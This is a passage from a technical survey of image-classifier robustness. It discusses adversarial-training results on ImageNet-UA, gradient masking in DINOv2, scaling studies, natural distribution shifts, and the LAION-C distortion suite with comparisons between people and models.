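Joint training is worthwhile when the defender knows both attacks, even though accuracy is about 5 points lower than it would be with no trade-off. The jointly trained networks fitted both attacks with 100% accuracy on their training images but did not generalise fully to new images.

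A mixed attack divides the budget, for example using half of the allowed L∞ change and half of the allowed rotation and shift. Although the network had trained against both L∞ attacks and rotations, mixing them lowered its accuracy by almost 10 points. Mixing L∞ and L1 attacks lowered accuracy by only about 3 points, on a sample of 1,000 images. A new attack can therefore be effective even when a network has already trained against each of its parts separately.

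### The 2023 rankings

The newer version of ImageNet-UA uses the full ImageNet and scores networks by UA2, their average accuracy over eight unforeseen attacks. These are some of the results of Kaufmann and colleagues:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under L∞ PGD (4/255) | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |
| ViT-base, L∞ training (4/255) | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
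| ConvNeXt-base, L∞ training (4/255) | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| Swin-base | 85.3% | 0.0% | 15.2% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training (5) | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training (8/255) | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 78.6% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

Adversarial training raises ResNet-50's UA2 from 1.6% to 10.0% with L∞ attacks and to 13.9% with L2 attacks. The gap between the two methods comes entirely from the JPEG attack. For L∞ training, UA2 rises steadily as the budget grows from 2/255 to 8/255, which is consistent with the 2020 results, where the clear decline came only at budgets above 8.

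The choice of network seems to matter more than the choice between L2 and L∞. With L∞ training at 4/255, a ResNet-50 has a UA2 of 7.9%, compared with 25.8% for ViT-base. Some of the gap may come from different training recipes.

ConvNeXt-V2-large had no adversarial training and fails on every image under the L∞ attack, yet its UA2 is higher than that of either adversarially trained ResNet-50. A model can therefore reach a moderate UA2 without being robust to L∞ attacks. With 198 million parameters each, ConvNeXt-V1 has a UA2 of 10.6% and ConvNeXt-V2 has 19.1%, while their clean accuracy differs by only 1.5 points. ConvNeXt-V2 adds a different normalisation layer and pretraining on unlabelled images, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

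Augmentation helps much less reliably. CutMix, which combines parts of different training images, raises ResNet-50's UA2 to 6.1%, but AugMix and DeepAugment together reach only 1.8%.

### Combining defences

Augmentation is more useful in combination with adversarial training. PixMix mixes training images with complex pictures such as fractals. By itself, it gives a CIFAR-10 network a UA2 of only 15.0%, but Kaufmann and colleagues found that adding it to L∞ training improved both clean accuracy and UA2:

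| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ (4/255) | 89.3% | 37.3% |
| L∞ (4/255) with PixMix | 91.4% | 45.1% |
| L∞ (8/255) | 84.3% | 41.4% |
| L∞ (8/255) with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |
| Meta Noise Generation | 88.9% | 51.1% |
| L∞ (4/255) with generated images | 92.4% | 51.5% |

Adding PixMix at the smaller budget gives a higher UA2 than doubling the budget, and 7 points more clean accuracy. The gain in UA2 is several times the gain in clean accuracy, so PixMix must do more than improve the network on ordinary images.

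Meta Noise Generation trains a second network to produce useful training perturbations for several norm-bounded attacks. The paper's main text reports that the method raises UA2 from 21.4% for the best norm-trained network to 51.1%, but its own results include an L∞-trained network with 39.8%, so the correct gain is 11.3 points. Adding a very large set of generated images to L∞ training gives a similar UA2 and higher clean accuracy. L2 training with generated images also reaches 51.2%, so it no longer has an advantage over L∞ training.

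On ImageNet-100, Kaufmann and colleagues tested perceptual adversarial training, which uses an LPIPS budget instead of a norm ball. They also tested variational regularisation, which adds a penalty for variation in the network's high-level features, presumably because features that change little under a known attack may also change little under others.

| Training on ImageNet-100 | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
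|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 88.7% | 3.2% |
| L∞ | 79.7% | 17.5% |
| L2 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| Perceptual | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| Perceptual with variational regularisation | 69.4% | 29.5% |

Perceptual training alone is only 1.2 points better than L2 training here, with the L2 baseline at 25.0%. The main text lists that baseline as 22.6%, which would make the gain 3.6 points. A gain of 1.2 points on about 5,000 test images could easily disappear in another training run. Variational regularisation adds a more convincing 3.3 points, but it lowers clean accuracy by 5.6 points, which means about 22% more errors on clean images than perceptual training alone. It may still be the right choice where attacks are common.

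### DINOv2's uncertain lead

DINOv2 leads the 2023 ranking without adversarial training, but its apparent robustness to L∞ attacks disappeared under AutoAttack. Kaufmann and colleagues found that a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size was enough to reduce DINOv2's accuracy to 0.8%. Adding attacks aimed at particular wrong classes reduced it to zero, while the same attacks lowered the L∞-trained ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%.

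PGD can fail because a network gives it no useful gradient. Tramèr and Boneh explain how this happened in networks trained against L∞ attacks on handwritten digits. The first layer learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most pixels in these images are 0, so a small change to one of them had no effect and its gradient was zero. An L1 or L2 attack could defeat the network by raising a few pixels above the threshold, but PGD had no gradient to follow towards those changes. Against attacks that don't use gradients, a network trained on L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together kept only about half its accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues do not establish whether something similar happens in DINOv2.

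DINOv2's true UA2 may still be above zero despite the L∞ result, because the eight core attacks search over different variables, such as displacements or the colours of polygons, and PGD may work better on those. But DINOv2's measured UA2 is less reliable than that of a network on which weak and strong attacks give similar accuracies.

DINOv2's lead is also small enough that a stronger version of one attack could nearly erase it. JPEG is the core attack closest in form to the L∞ attack, since it limits the change to each compressed coefficient, as L∞ does for each pixel value. If a better search lowered DINOv2's JPEG accuracy from 14.3% to zero, its UA2 would fall to 25.9%, almost the same as the 25.8% of the adversarially trained ViT-base. A better search might lower ViT-base's score too, so we can't tell which network is more robust until somebody runs the same stronger attacks on both.

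### More data or larger models

DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images, which raises the question of whether large training sets make models robust to unfamiliar distortions. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It tested them on six groups of distortions, including ImageNet-C, geometric masks and the artistic pictures of ImageNet-R. It scored them by attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after distortion.

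Looking only at the amount of data $x$, the study fitted

$$\mathrm{ASR}=-3.16\log_{10}(x)+55.53,$$

so ten times more data goes with a success rate 3.2 points lower. But models with more data also tended to be larger. When the study included the number of parameters, it obtained

$$\mathrm{ASR}=-0.46\log_{10}(x_{\text{data}})-12.53\log_{10}(x_{\text{model}})+137.67.$$

At a fixed model size, ten times more data goes with a reduction in the success rate of less than half a point, while ten times more parameters go with a reduction of 12.5 points. The SigLIP models had about 155 times as much data as DINOv2. The first formula predicts a 6.9-point advantage from the extra data, and the second predicts only 1.0. In fact, the largest DINOv2 model had the lowest success rate, at 10.3%, and the largest SigLIP models had slightly higher rates.

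The researchers think DINOv2's carefully selected training images may explain this. That is plausible, but DINOv2 also differs from the other models in how it was trained, and comparing 36 models from a limited number of families can't separate all these influences. None of the distortions used gradients, so a low success rate here doesn't imply a high UA2. The study's average-case results also depend on whether the distortions were new to models trained on billions of web images.

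### From synthetic corruptions to real photographs

Synthetic corruptions are convenient because a program can apply them to any image, but classifiers must also handle photographs that differ from their training images in less regular ways. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions included 38 corruptions and several norm-bounded attacks. The natural ones used unmodified images from datasets such as ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes.

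A more accurate classifier usually does better on new photographs too, so Taori and colleagues separated robustness from accuracy. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1$ be a model's accuracy on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the new images. They fitted a curve $\beta$ to models with no special robustness training, which gives the $\mathrm{acc}_2$ to expect from a given $\mathrm{acc}_1$. Effective robustness is

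$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

Relative robustness is the change in $\mathrm{acc}_2$ that a method produces. Suppose a new training method raises a network's accuracy from 76% to 78% on the standard test and from 64% to 66% on new photographs. Its relative robustness is 2 points. But if ordinary networks with 78% standard accuracy typically reach 66.5% on the new photographs, its effective robustness is −0.5 points, so the improvement is no more than the higher standard accuracy would predict.

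Standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly ($r^2=1.00$) and on ObjectNet nearly as well (0.95). Most methods that improved robustness to synthetic distortions gave no effective robustness on the natural tests. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, but the gains were small and uneven. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had −0.23 points.

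Adversarial training did better on video. Taori and colleagues scored models on the worst frame among neighbouring frames that look similar to people. On one video set, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But their low standard accuracy outweighed this gain. The average relative robustness of the ResNet-50 models was −8.5 points, so the ordinary network would have given a user more correct answers on these videos.

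A reference model can shape even a test made of natural photographs. ImageNet-A, another test in the study, contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models with lower standard accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while above that level scores rose rapidly with standard accuracy. The sharp bend at ResNet-50's accuracy probably comes from how the images were selected, not from anything special about networks at that level.

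*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) disputed the pessimistic conclusion, arguing that larger models and synthetic augmentation can help with some real shifts, especially changes in texture and image style, but not all. The two positions are easier to reconcile if transfer depends on how closely the training augmentations resemble the test shift, as it did for Mintun and colleagues. The new photographs in ImageNetV2 need not be blurred or foggy, so there is little reason to expect training on blur and fog to help with them. The lack of transfer to ImageNetV2 therefore leaves open whether such training helps with photographs that are blurred or foggy.

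*CNS-Bench* (2025) is meant to make synthetic tests more realistic while keeping control over their strength. It uses diffusion models, which generate pictures from text descriptions, to produce gradually increasing changes, and it tests more than 40 classifiers on them. A continuous scale can show whether one classifier loses accuracy more gradually than another that is more accurate overall. But a generator can change the object along with its surroundings, so people would still need to check that the original label holds, as they did for the generated digits of Song and colleagues.

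A camera avoids that problem because the distortion happens while it takes the picture. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, built ImageNet-ES by taking 202,000 pictures with a real camera in a testbed that let them vary the environment and the camera's sensor settings. Training on these variations as well as the usual digital augmentations made a model more robust on both ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-C. The gain on ImageNet-C is better evidence of transfer because ImageNet-ES has the same kinds of variation as the training data, but it shows transfer from real distortions to synthetic ones.

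Baek and colleagues also found that methods for detecting out-of-distribution images did not handle these changes, so a system can't rely on such a detector to identify unsuitable pictures. Controlling the camera's sensor settings to take a better picture is more promising. Their results suggest that this can significantly improve accuracy without a larger model.

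## Keeping corruptions unseen when models train on web images

The networks in the first ImageNet-C results had trained only on clean ImageNet photographs, so fog, glass blur and heavy noise were new to them or very rare. Many current models train instead on images scraped from the web. Li and colleagues, who built the LAION-C suite, searched one such collection, LAION-400M, and easily found images that resemble ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. A model may therefore score high on ImageNet-C only because it trained on similar corruptions.

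Hendrycks and Dietterich meant the suite to test classifiers on unseen distortions, and they discouraged training on it. A developer who trains on hundreds of millions of web images can hardly follow this advice, because someone would first have to find and remove every blurred or noisy image. Exposure to such images during training doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a classifier copes with blur, regardless of how it learned to.

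The problem is much smaller for networks trained only on ImageNet, and researchers still use these networks. *WISE-ATTA* (2026), a study of test-time adaptation, tests a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 on all 15 corruptions. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) still treats ImageNet-C as a standard benchmark.

### How much room ImageNet-C has left

The lowest recent mCE appears to be 19.6, reported in *DINOv3* (2025) for a 7-billion-parameter network of the same name. The researchers kept the network fixed and trained only a final linear layer on ImageNet. They tested other large networks the same way.

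Part of every mCE comes from mistakes the network also makes on clean images. Since a constant error of 99.9% gives an mCE of about 129, a constant error of 11.6% gives about 129 × 11.6/99.9 ≈ 15. The fourth column of the table lists this figure for each network, and the last column lists the remainder, which is due to corruption.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | mCE if corruption did no harm | Remainder |
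|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (2019 result) | 23.9% | 76.7 | 30.9 | 45.8 |
| EVA-CLIP | 12.1% | 33.0 | 15.6 | 17.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | 10.9% | 30.0 | 14.1 | 15.9 |
| PE-core | 10.7% | 22.7 | 13.8 | 8.9 |
| DINOv2 | 12.7% | 24.1 | 16.4 | 7.7 |
| DINOv3 | 11.6% | 19.6 | 15.0 | 4.6 |

The remainder fell by nine tenths from ResNet-50 to DINOv3. ImageNet-C is therefore close to saturated for the best network, which would make most of its remaining errors even without corruption. But ImageNet-C still separates strong networks. SigLIP 2 and PE-core have almost the same clean error, and both were trained on very large sets of images paired with text, yet their mCEs differ by more than 7 points, so exposure to web images can't fully explain a good score.

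Other recent results are much further from the limit. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 25.7% for CLIP on ImageNet-C, with 55.0% on brightness and 13.0% on Gaussian noise. CLIP had to choose among the class names without any training on ImageNet, and this task is harder than the DINOv3 test. Studies of adaptation often use only level 5, so the average may not cover all five levels.

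The mild levels seem to have lost the most value as a test. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that Gaussian noise visibly lowers CLIP's accuracy only from level 3 upwards, and shot noise only from level 4. Some corruptions still noticeably lower the accuracy of large models. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), glass blur reduced the ImageNet accuracy of a large CLIP model by 9.4%.

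### The six distortions of LAION-C

Li and colleagues wanted distortions so artificial that even a web-scale collection would rarely contain them. They started with a larger pool and kept six that were hard for current models and varied in difficulty for people. The strengths below are for the mildest and strongest of the five levels.

| Distortion | What it does | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
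| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a piece of another photograph of similar average colour | Tiles 4 pixels wide | Tiles 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Shifts random rectangles sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 rectangles, shifted by 8% of the image width | 20 rectangles, shifted by 200% |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the image as short, slightly bent line segments | 224 columns, 1-pixel steps | 60 columns, 8-pixel steps |
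| Geometric Shapes | Covers the image with squares, circles, stars and other figures | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes on pieces of other photographs, each 16 × 16 pixels | 100 pieces | 1,200 pieces |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid | ±50 | ±150 to 255 |

(The paper describes the Mosaic setting as the number of tiles along each side, but also labels it as tile size. Only the second reading makes sense, because more tiles would make the picture clearer and accuracy falls as the number rises.)

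The images come from ImageNet's validation set. Li and colleagues grouped some of its classes into 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat, chair and tool, and removed pictures that showed objects from two categories. They kept 273 images per category, which gives 16 × 273 × 6 × 5 = 131,040 distorted images. With this many images, a difference of 3% between two models is statistically significant. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

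Li and colleagues strengthened each distortion until either people or a ViT-B network could only guess at level 5, and chose the other levels so that accuracy fell gradually from nearly perfect. This leaves plenty of room for better models to score higher, but it doesn't make the distortions equally hard, since people may have fallen to chance first on one distortion and the network first on another. At level 5, a larger network, ViT-Huge, still classified 56.6% of Luminance Checkerboard images correctly, compared with 14.7% of Mosaic images.

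### People and models on LAION-C

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and two language models that accept images, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The language models answered questions about a sample of 48,000 images.

They also tested 19 students in a darkened cabin. Each student saw an image for 2.5 seconds, more than ten times as long as in the experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The practice images had other distortions, so that nobody could get used to the test distortions in advance. Each student classified 600 images, for a total of 11,400 trials.

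The table shows accuracy averaged over the five levels. "Best network" is the highest score among the 16 vision models with published results for each distortion.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best network | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 34.9% | 28.0% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 37.0% | 18.8% |
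| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 46.2% | 20.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 23.4% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 7.0% |
| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 70.5% | 54.1% | 50.2% | 19.9% |

The best network, EVA-G, averaged 67.5%. Networks beat the best person by 18 to 41 points on Luminance Checkerboard, Geometric Shapes and Stickers. On the other three distortions, the best networks and the best people were within 5 points of each other, and people beat every network on the strongest Vertical Lines. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers.

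The small differences are uncertain. Each student apparently saw only two of the six distortions, with 300 images of each, so about six people faced any one distortion, and the 55.2% average for the best person combines results from several people. With 300 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points. Picking the best of six people also tends to overstate that person's accuracy. Neither problem is big enough to explain the large differences.

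Networks may do better than people on covered objects partly because they use the background. Li and colleagues note that stickers hide nearly the whole image at the higher levels, and that some models still find the right answer from faint background cues. The people and the models made largely different mistakes. GPT-4o tended to err differently on Stickers, naming something shown on the stickers instead of the object beneath them.

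GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024 and have had several successors, so their scores are not a guide to what current language models can do.

### Training on the distortions

Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-Huge on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the LAION-C distortions applied, to test whether the distorted images still contain evidence of their class.

| Distortion | Before | After | After, level 5 only |
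|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 47.7% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 90.0% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 93.4% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 92.5% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 73.7% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 14.3% |

(The published results by level for Stickers average 61.0% after training, not 67.4%, so the last figure in that row is uncertain. The results by level before training are also inconsistent with the overall ones for Stickers and Geometric Shapes.)

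Training on Vertical Lines raised accuracy at level 5 from 19.4% to 90.0%, so the distorted pictures still contained useful evidence that the network had not learned to use. On Stickers at level 5, even a network trained on them is right only 14.3% of the time. The 1,200 stickers have a combined area about six times that of the picture. Placed at random, they would leave well under 1% of its middle visible, although Li and colleagues estimate that about 8% of the object still shows. Either way, a low score on these images is weak evidence of how well a model generalises.

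The accuracy after training is better understood as a level known to be achievable, although Li and colleagues treat it as an upper bound that no normal model can be expected to reach. One CLIP network without this training scores 98.6% on Luminance Checkerboard, slightly above the supposed bound of 97.8%, and more careful training might raise the other bounds. The trained network may also rely on features that people would not use, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so its success doesn't prove that the object is recognisable.

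### Is LAION-C really less familiar?

Li and colleagues give three pieces of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. The first is their search of LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related concepts. The examples they found show that such pictures exist in the collection, but not how common they are. A fair comparison would also need the same search for LAION-C's distortions. Photomosaics and glitch art are popular online, and the Glitched distortion is itself based on a public program for making glitch art. LAION-C's versions may be stronger or stranger than most of these pictures, but a search for ImageNet-C's corruptions can't establish that.

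Li and colleagues also compare accuracy on versions of both suites with the same 16 categories. Modern models reach a plateau on ImageNet-C but have lower and more varied scores on LAION-C. The researchers reason that a suite on which the same models do much worse is probably further from the models' training data. But a distortion can be hard without being unfamiliar. For example, doubling the strength of ImageNet-C's blur would lower accuracy without making blur any rarer on the web. The argument is especially weak for LAION-C because its designers chose the distortion levels to bring accuracy down to chance.

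A better test would first match the suites' difficulty, as Mintun and colleagues did for ImageNet-C-bar. A designer could choose severity levels at which a network trained only on ImageNet scores 40% on both ImageNet-C and LAION-C, then test a network trained on web images. If the second network scored 85% on ImageNet-C and only 60% on LAION-C (invented figures), exposure would be a plausible reason for the gap. Another option is to train a web-trained network further on each suite's distortions and compare the gains. If the gain was far smaller for ImageNet-C, and accuracy on neither suite was close to 100% beforehand, the network was probably already more familiar with ImageNet-C's corruptions.

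The remaining evidence is a feature distance called FID (Fréchet Inception Distance). A network, here a ViT-B trained as part of CLIP, turns every picture in two collections into a list of features. With $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ for the average lists and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ for the covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary together,

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

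The distance from LAION is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This comparison doesn't depend on whether models answer correctly, which is an advantage over accuracy. However, stronger distortions probably change the features more, so strength could explain some of the difference.

FID also compares whole collections, but a model may need only a small share of similar pictures to learn a distortion. Suppose a single feature equals 10 in every blurred picture and 0 in every other picture. A collection with no blurred pictures then has an FID of 100 from a fully blurred test set, and a collection that is 1% blurred has an FID of 99. In a collection of 400 million pictures, that 1% would be 4 million pictures, more than ImageNet-C contains. Mintun and colleagues found that distances between averages have the same weakness when they trained networks on training data that contained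 small shares of impulse noise.

LAION-C is still probably less familiar to these models than ImageNet-C. Photographs redrawn in bent vertical lines are very likely rarer online than blurred ones, and the large gain from training on the redrawn ones fits that view. But the size of the difference is unknown, and it may vary a great deal among the six distortions.

A training method can also prepare a model for a corruption. EVA networks learned partly by filling in hidden patches of images, and Li and colleagues suggest that this helps them recognise partly covered objects. If so, the Stickers corruption is less new to EVA than it seems, even if no training image had stickers on it. The results only partly fit this explanation. BEiT-v2, which also trained with hidden patches, does well on Stickers for its size, but its large version scores only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes, below ResNet-50.

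### What the new ranking adds

Li and colleagues say that LAION-C distinguishes models better than older suites, because the standard deviation across nine LAION-trained models is about 27%, compared with about 10% on other suites. The 27% probably includes differences between severity levels. Four LAION-trained models with published averages score between 36.4% and 57.3%, a standard deviation of only about 10 points. Severity levels that range from near-perfect accuracy to chance would easily account for the rest, but that variation doesn't help tell two models apart.

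The order of the models is more informative. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the two suites' rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.66, which means that about 83% of pairs of models came in the same order on both suites. Such close agreement with an unfamiliar suite would be surprising if high ImageNet-C scores reflected little except exposure to its corruptions in training. Much of what ImageNet-C measures in these models therefore seems to carry over to stranger distortions. Li and colleagues emphasise the disagreements between the rankings, which are a good reason to run both tests.

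### Artificial distortions and deployment

No camera produces Mosaic or Vertical Lines, so one can object that results on LAION-C are a poor guide to how a classifier will perform in use. Li and colleagues reply that the suite is a stand-in for unforeseen challenges. They argue that realistic corruptions can't serve this purpose because the images used to train web-trained models probably include all of them.

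The reply is reasonable, but it relies on the assumption that models that handle one unfamiliar distortion will tend to handle others. The results within LAION-C give mixed support for this. The large BEiT-v2 beats ViT-Huge on Stickers by 43.8% to 24.6% but loses to it on Geometric Shapes by 11.8% to 64.4%, even though both distortions cover the object with small patches. It is therefore risky to infer from either result how a model will cope with something like a cracked lens.

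There is better evidence that ordinary corruptions help to predict real failures. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that other researchers had rephotographed from a screen or a print. They applied nine synthetic corruptions at levels 2 and 4 to the originals and recorded the probability each of 44 classifiers assigned to the correct class. For each classifier, they then averaged this probability over the corruptions for every image it had labelled correctly when clean, and ranked those images by the average.

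| Ranking used to choose 20% of the images | Failures found, mild screen conditions | Failures found, mild print conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the clean image | 58% | 36% |
| Average over natural transformations | 60% | 37% |
| Average over synthetic corruptions | 67% | 45% |

Choosing images at random would find about 20% of the failures. The synthetic corruptions therefore help predict failures, though the classifier's confidence on the clean image already provides most of the gain over chance. The ranking became less effective when Wei and colleagues replaced each image's corruption results with those of another image from the same class, so the image's own results matter.

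This experiment predicts which images a given classifier will get wrong, but a buyer usually wants to know which classifier to choose. It also used ordinary corruptions. Repeating it with LAION-C's distortions would directly test the claim that they stand in for unseen challenges. If they were as good as ordinary corruptions at finding the images a classifier gets wrong when they are photographed again, the objection would be much weaker. Until that is tested, a developer who expects fog or motion blur has more reason to use ImageNet-C or real photographs, even if the model has seen similar pictures in training.

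### Later use and newer suites

Few later studies seem to use LAION-C. In *Back to Source*, Yang, Chen and Huang (2026) use it to test a ViT-base network that adapts to changing distortions while also detecting objects of unknown classes. They test on ImageNet-C at level 5, but on LAION-C only at level 3 because of its difficulty. Scores at that level can't be compared with the five-level averages of Li and colleagues. The difficulty of level 3 also varies by distortion, as ViT-Huge scored 95.1% on Luminance Checkerboard at that level and 35.8% on Mosaic.

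Suites from 2026 have mostly addressed other problems. *VLM-RobustBench* covers 49 types of corruption for vision-language models, 42 of them at three strengths and seven that are either on or off. It scores models by a version of mCE. Because these models can sometimes answer from the text of the question alone, a second score compares what a model loses under corruption with what it gained from seeing the picture. The two scores rank models differently. The Qwen models tend to have a lower mCE, while InternVL3.5 does better on the second score. Wei and colleagues also mention Bench-C, which examines changes in both confidence and correctness under corruption. These measurements add detail but don't solve the problem of exposure, and *VLM-RobustBench* still includes familiar corruptions such as glass blur.

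LAION-C may not stay unfamiliar to models either. Its code and images are public, and each image's file name includes the correct category. Li and colleagues ask people not to train on the suite except for analysis, but a program that gathers images from the web may collect them anyway. Exposure could inflate scores considerably. In their own experiment, training on the distortions raised accuracy on Vertical Lines from 51.2% to 93.6%. A designer could keep some distortions private, or invent new ones after a model has finished training. But other researchers could not check private distortions as easily, and every new set would need its own severity levels and tests with people.
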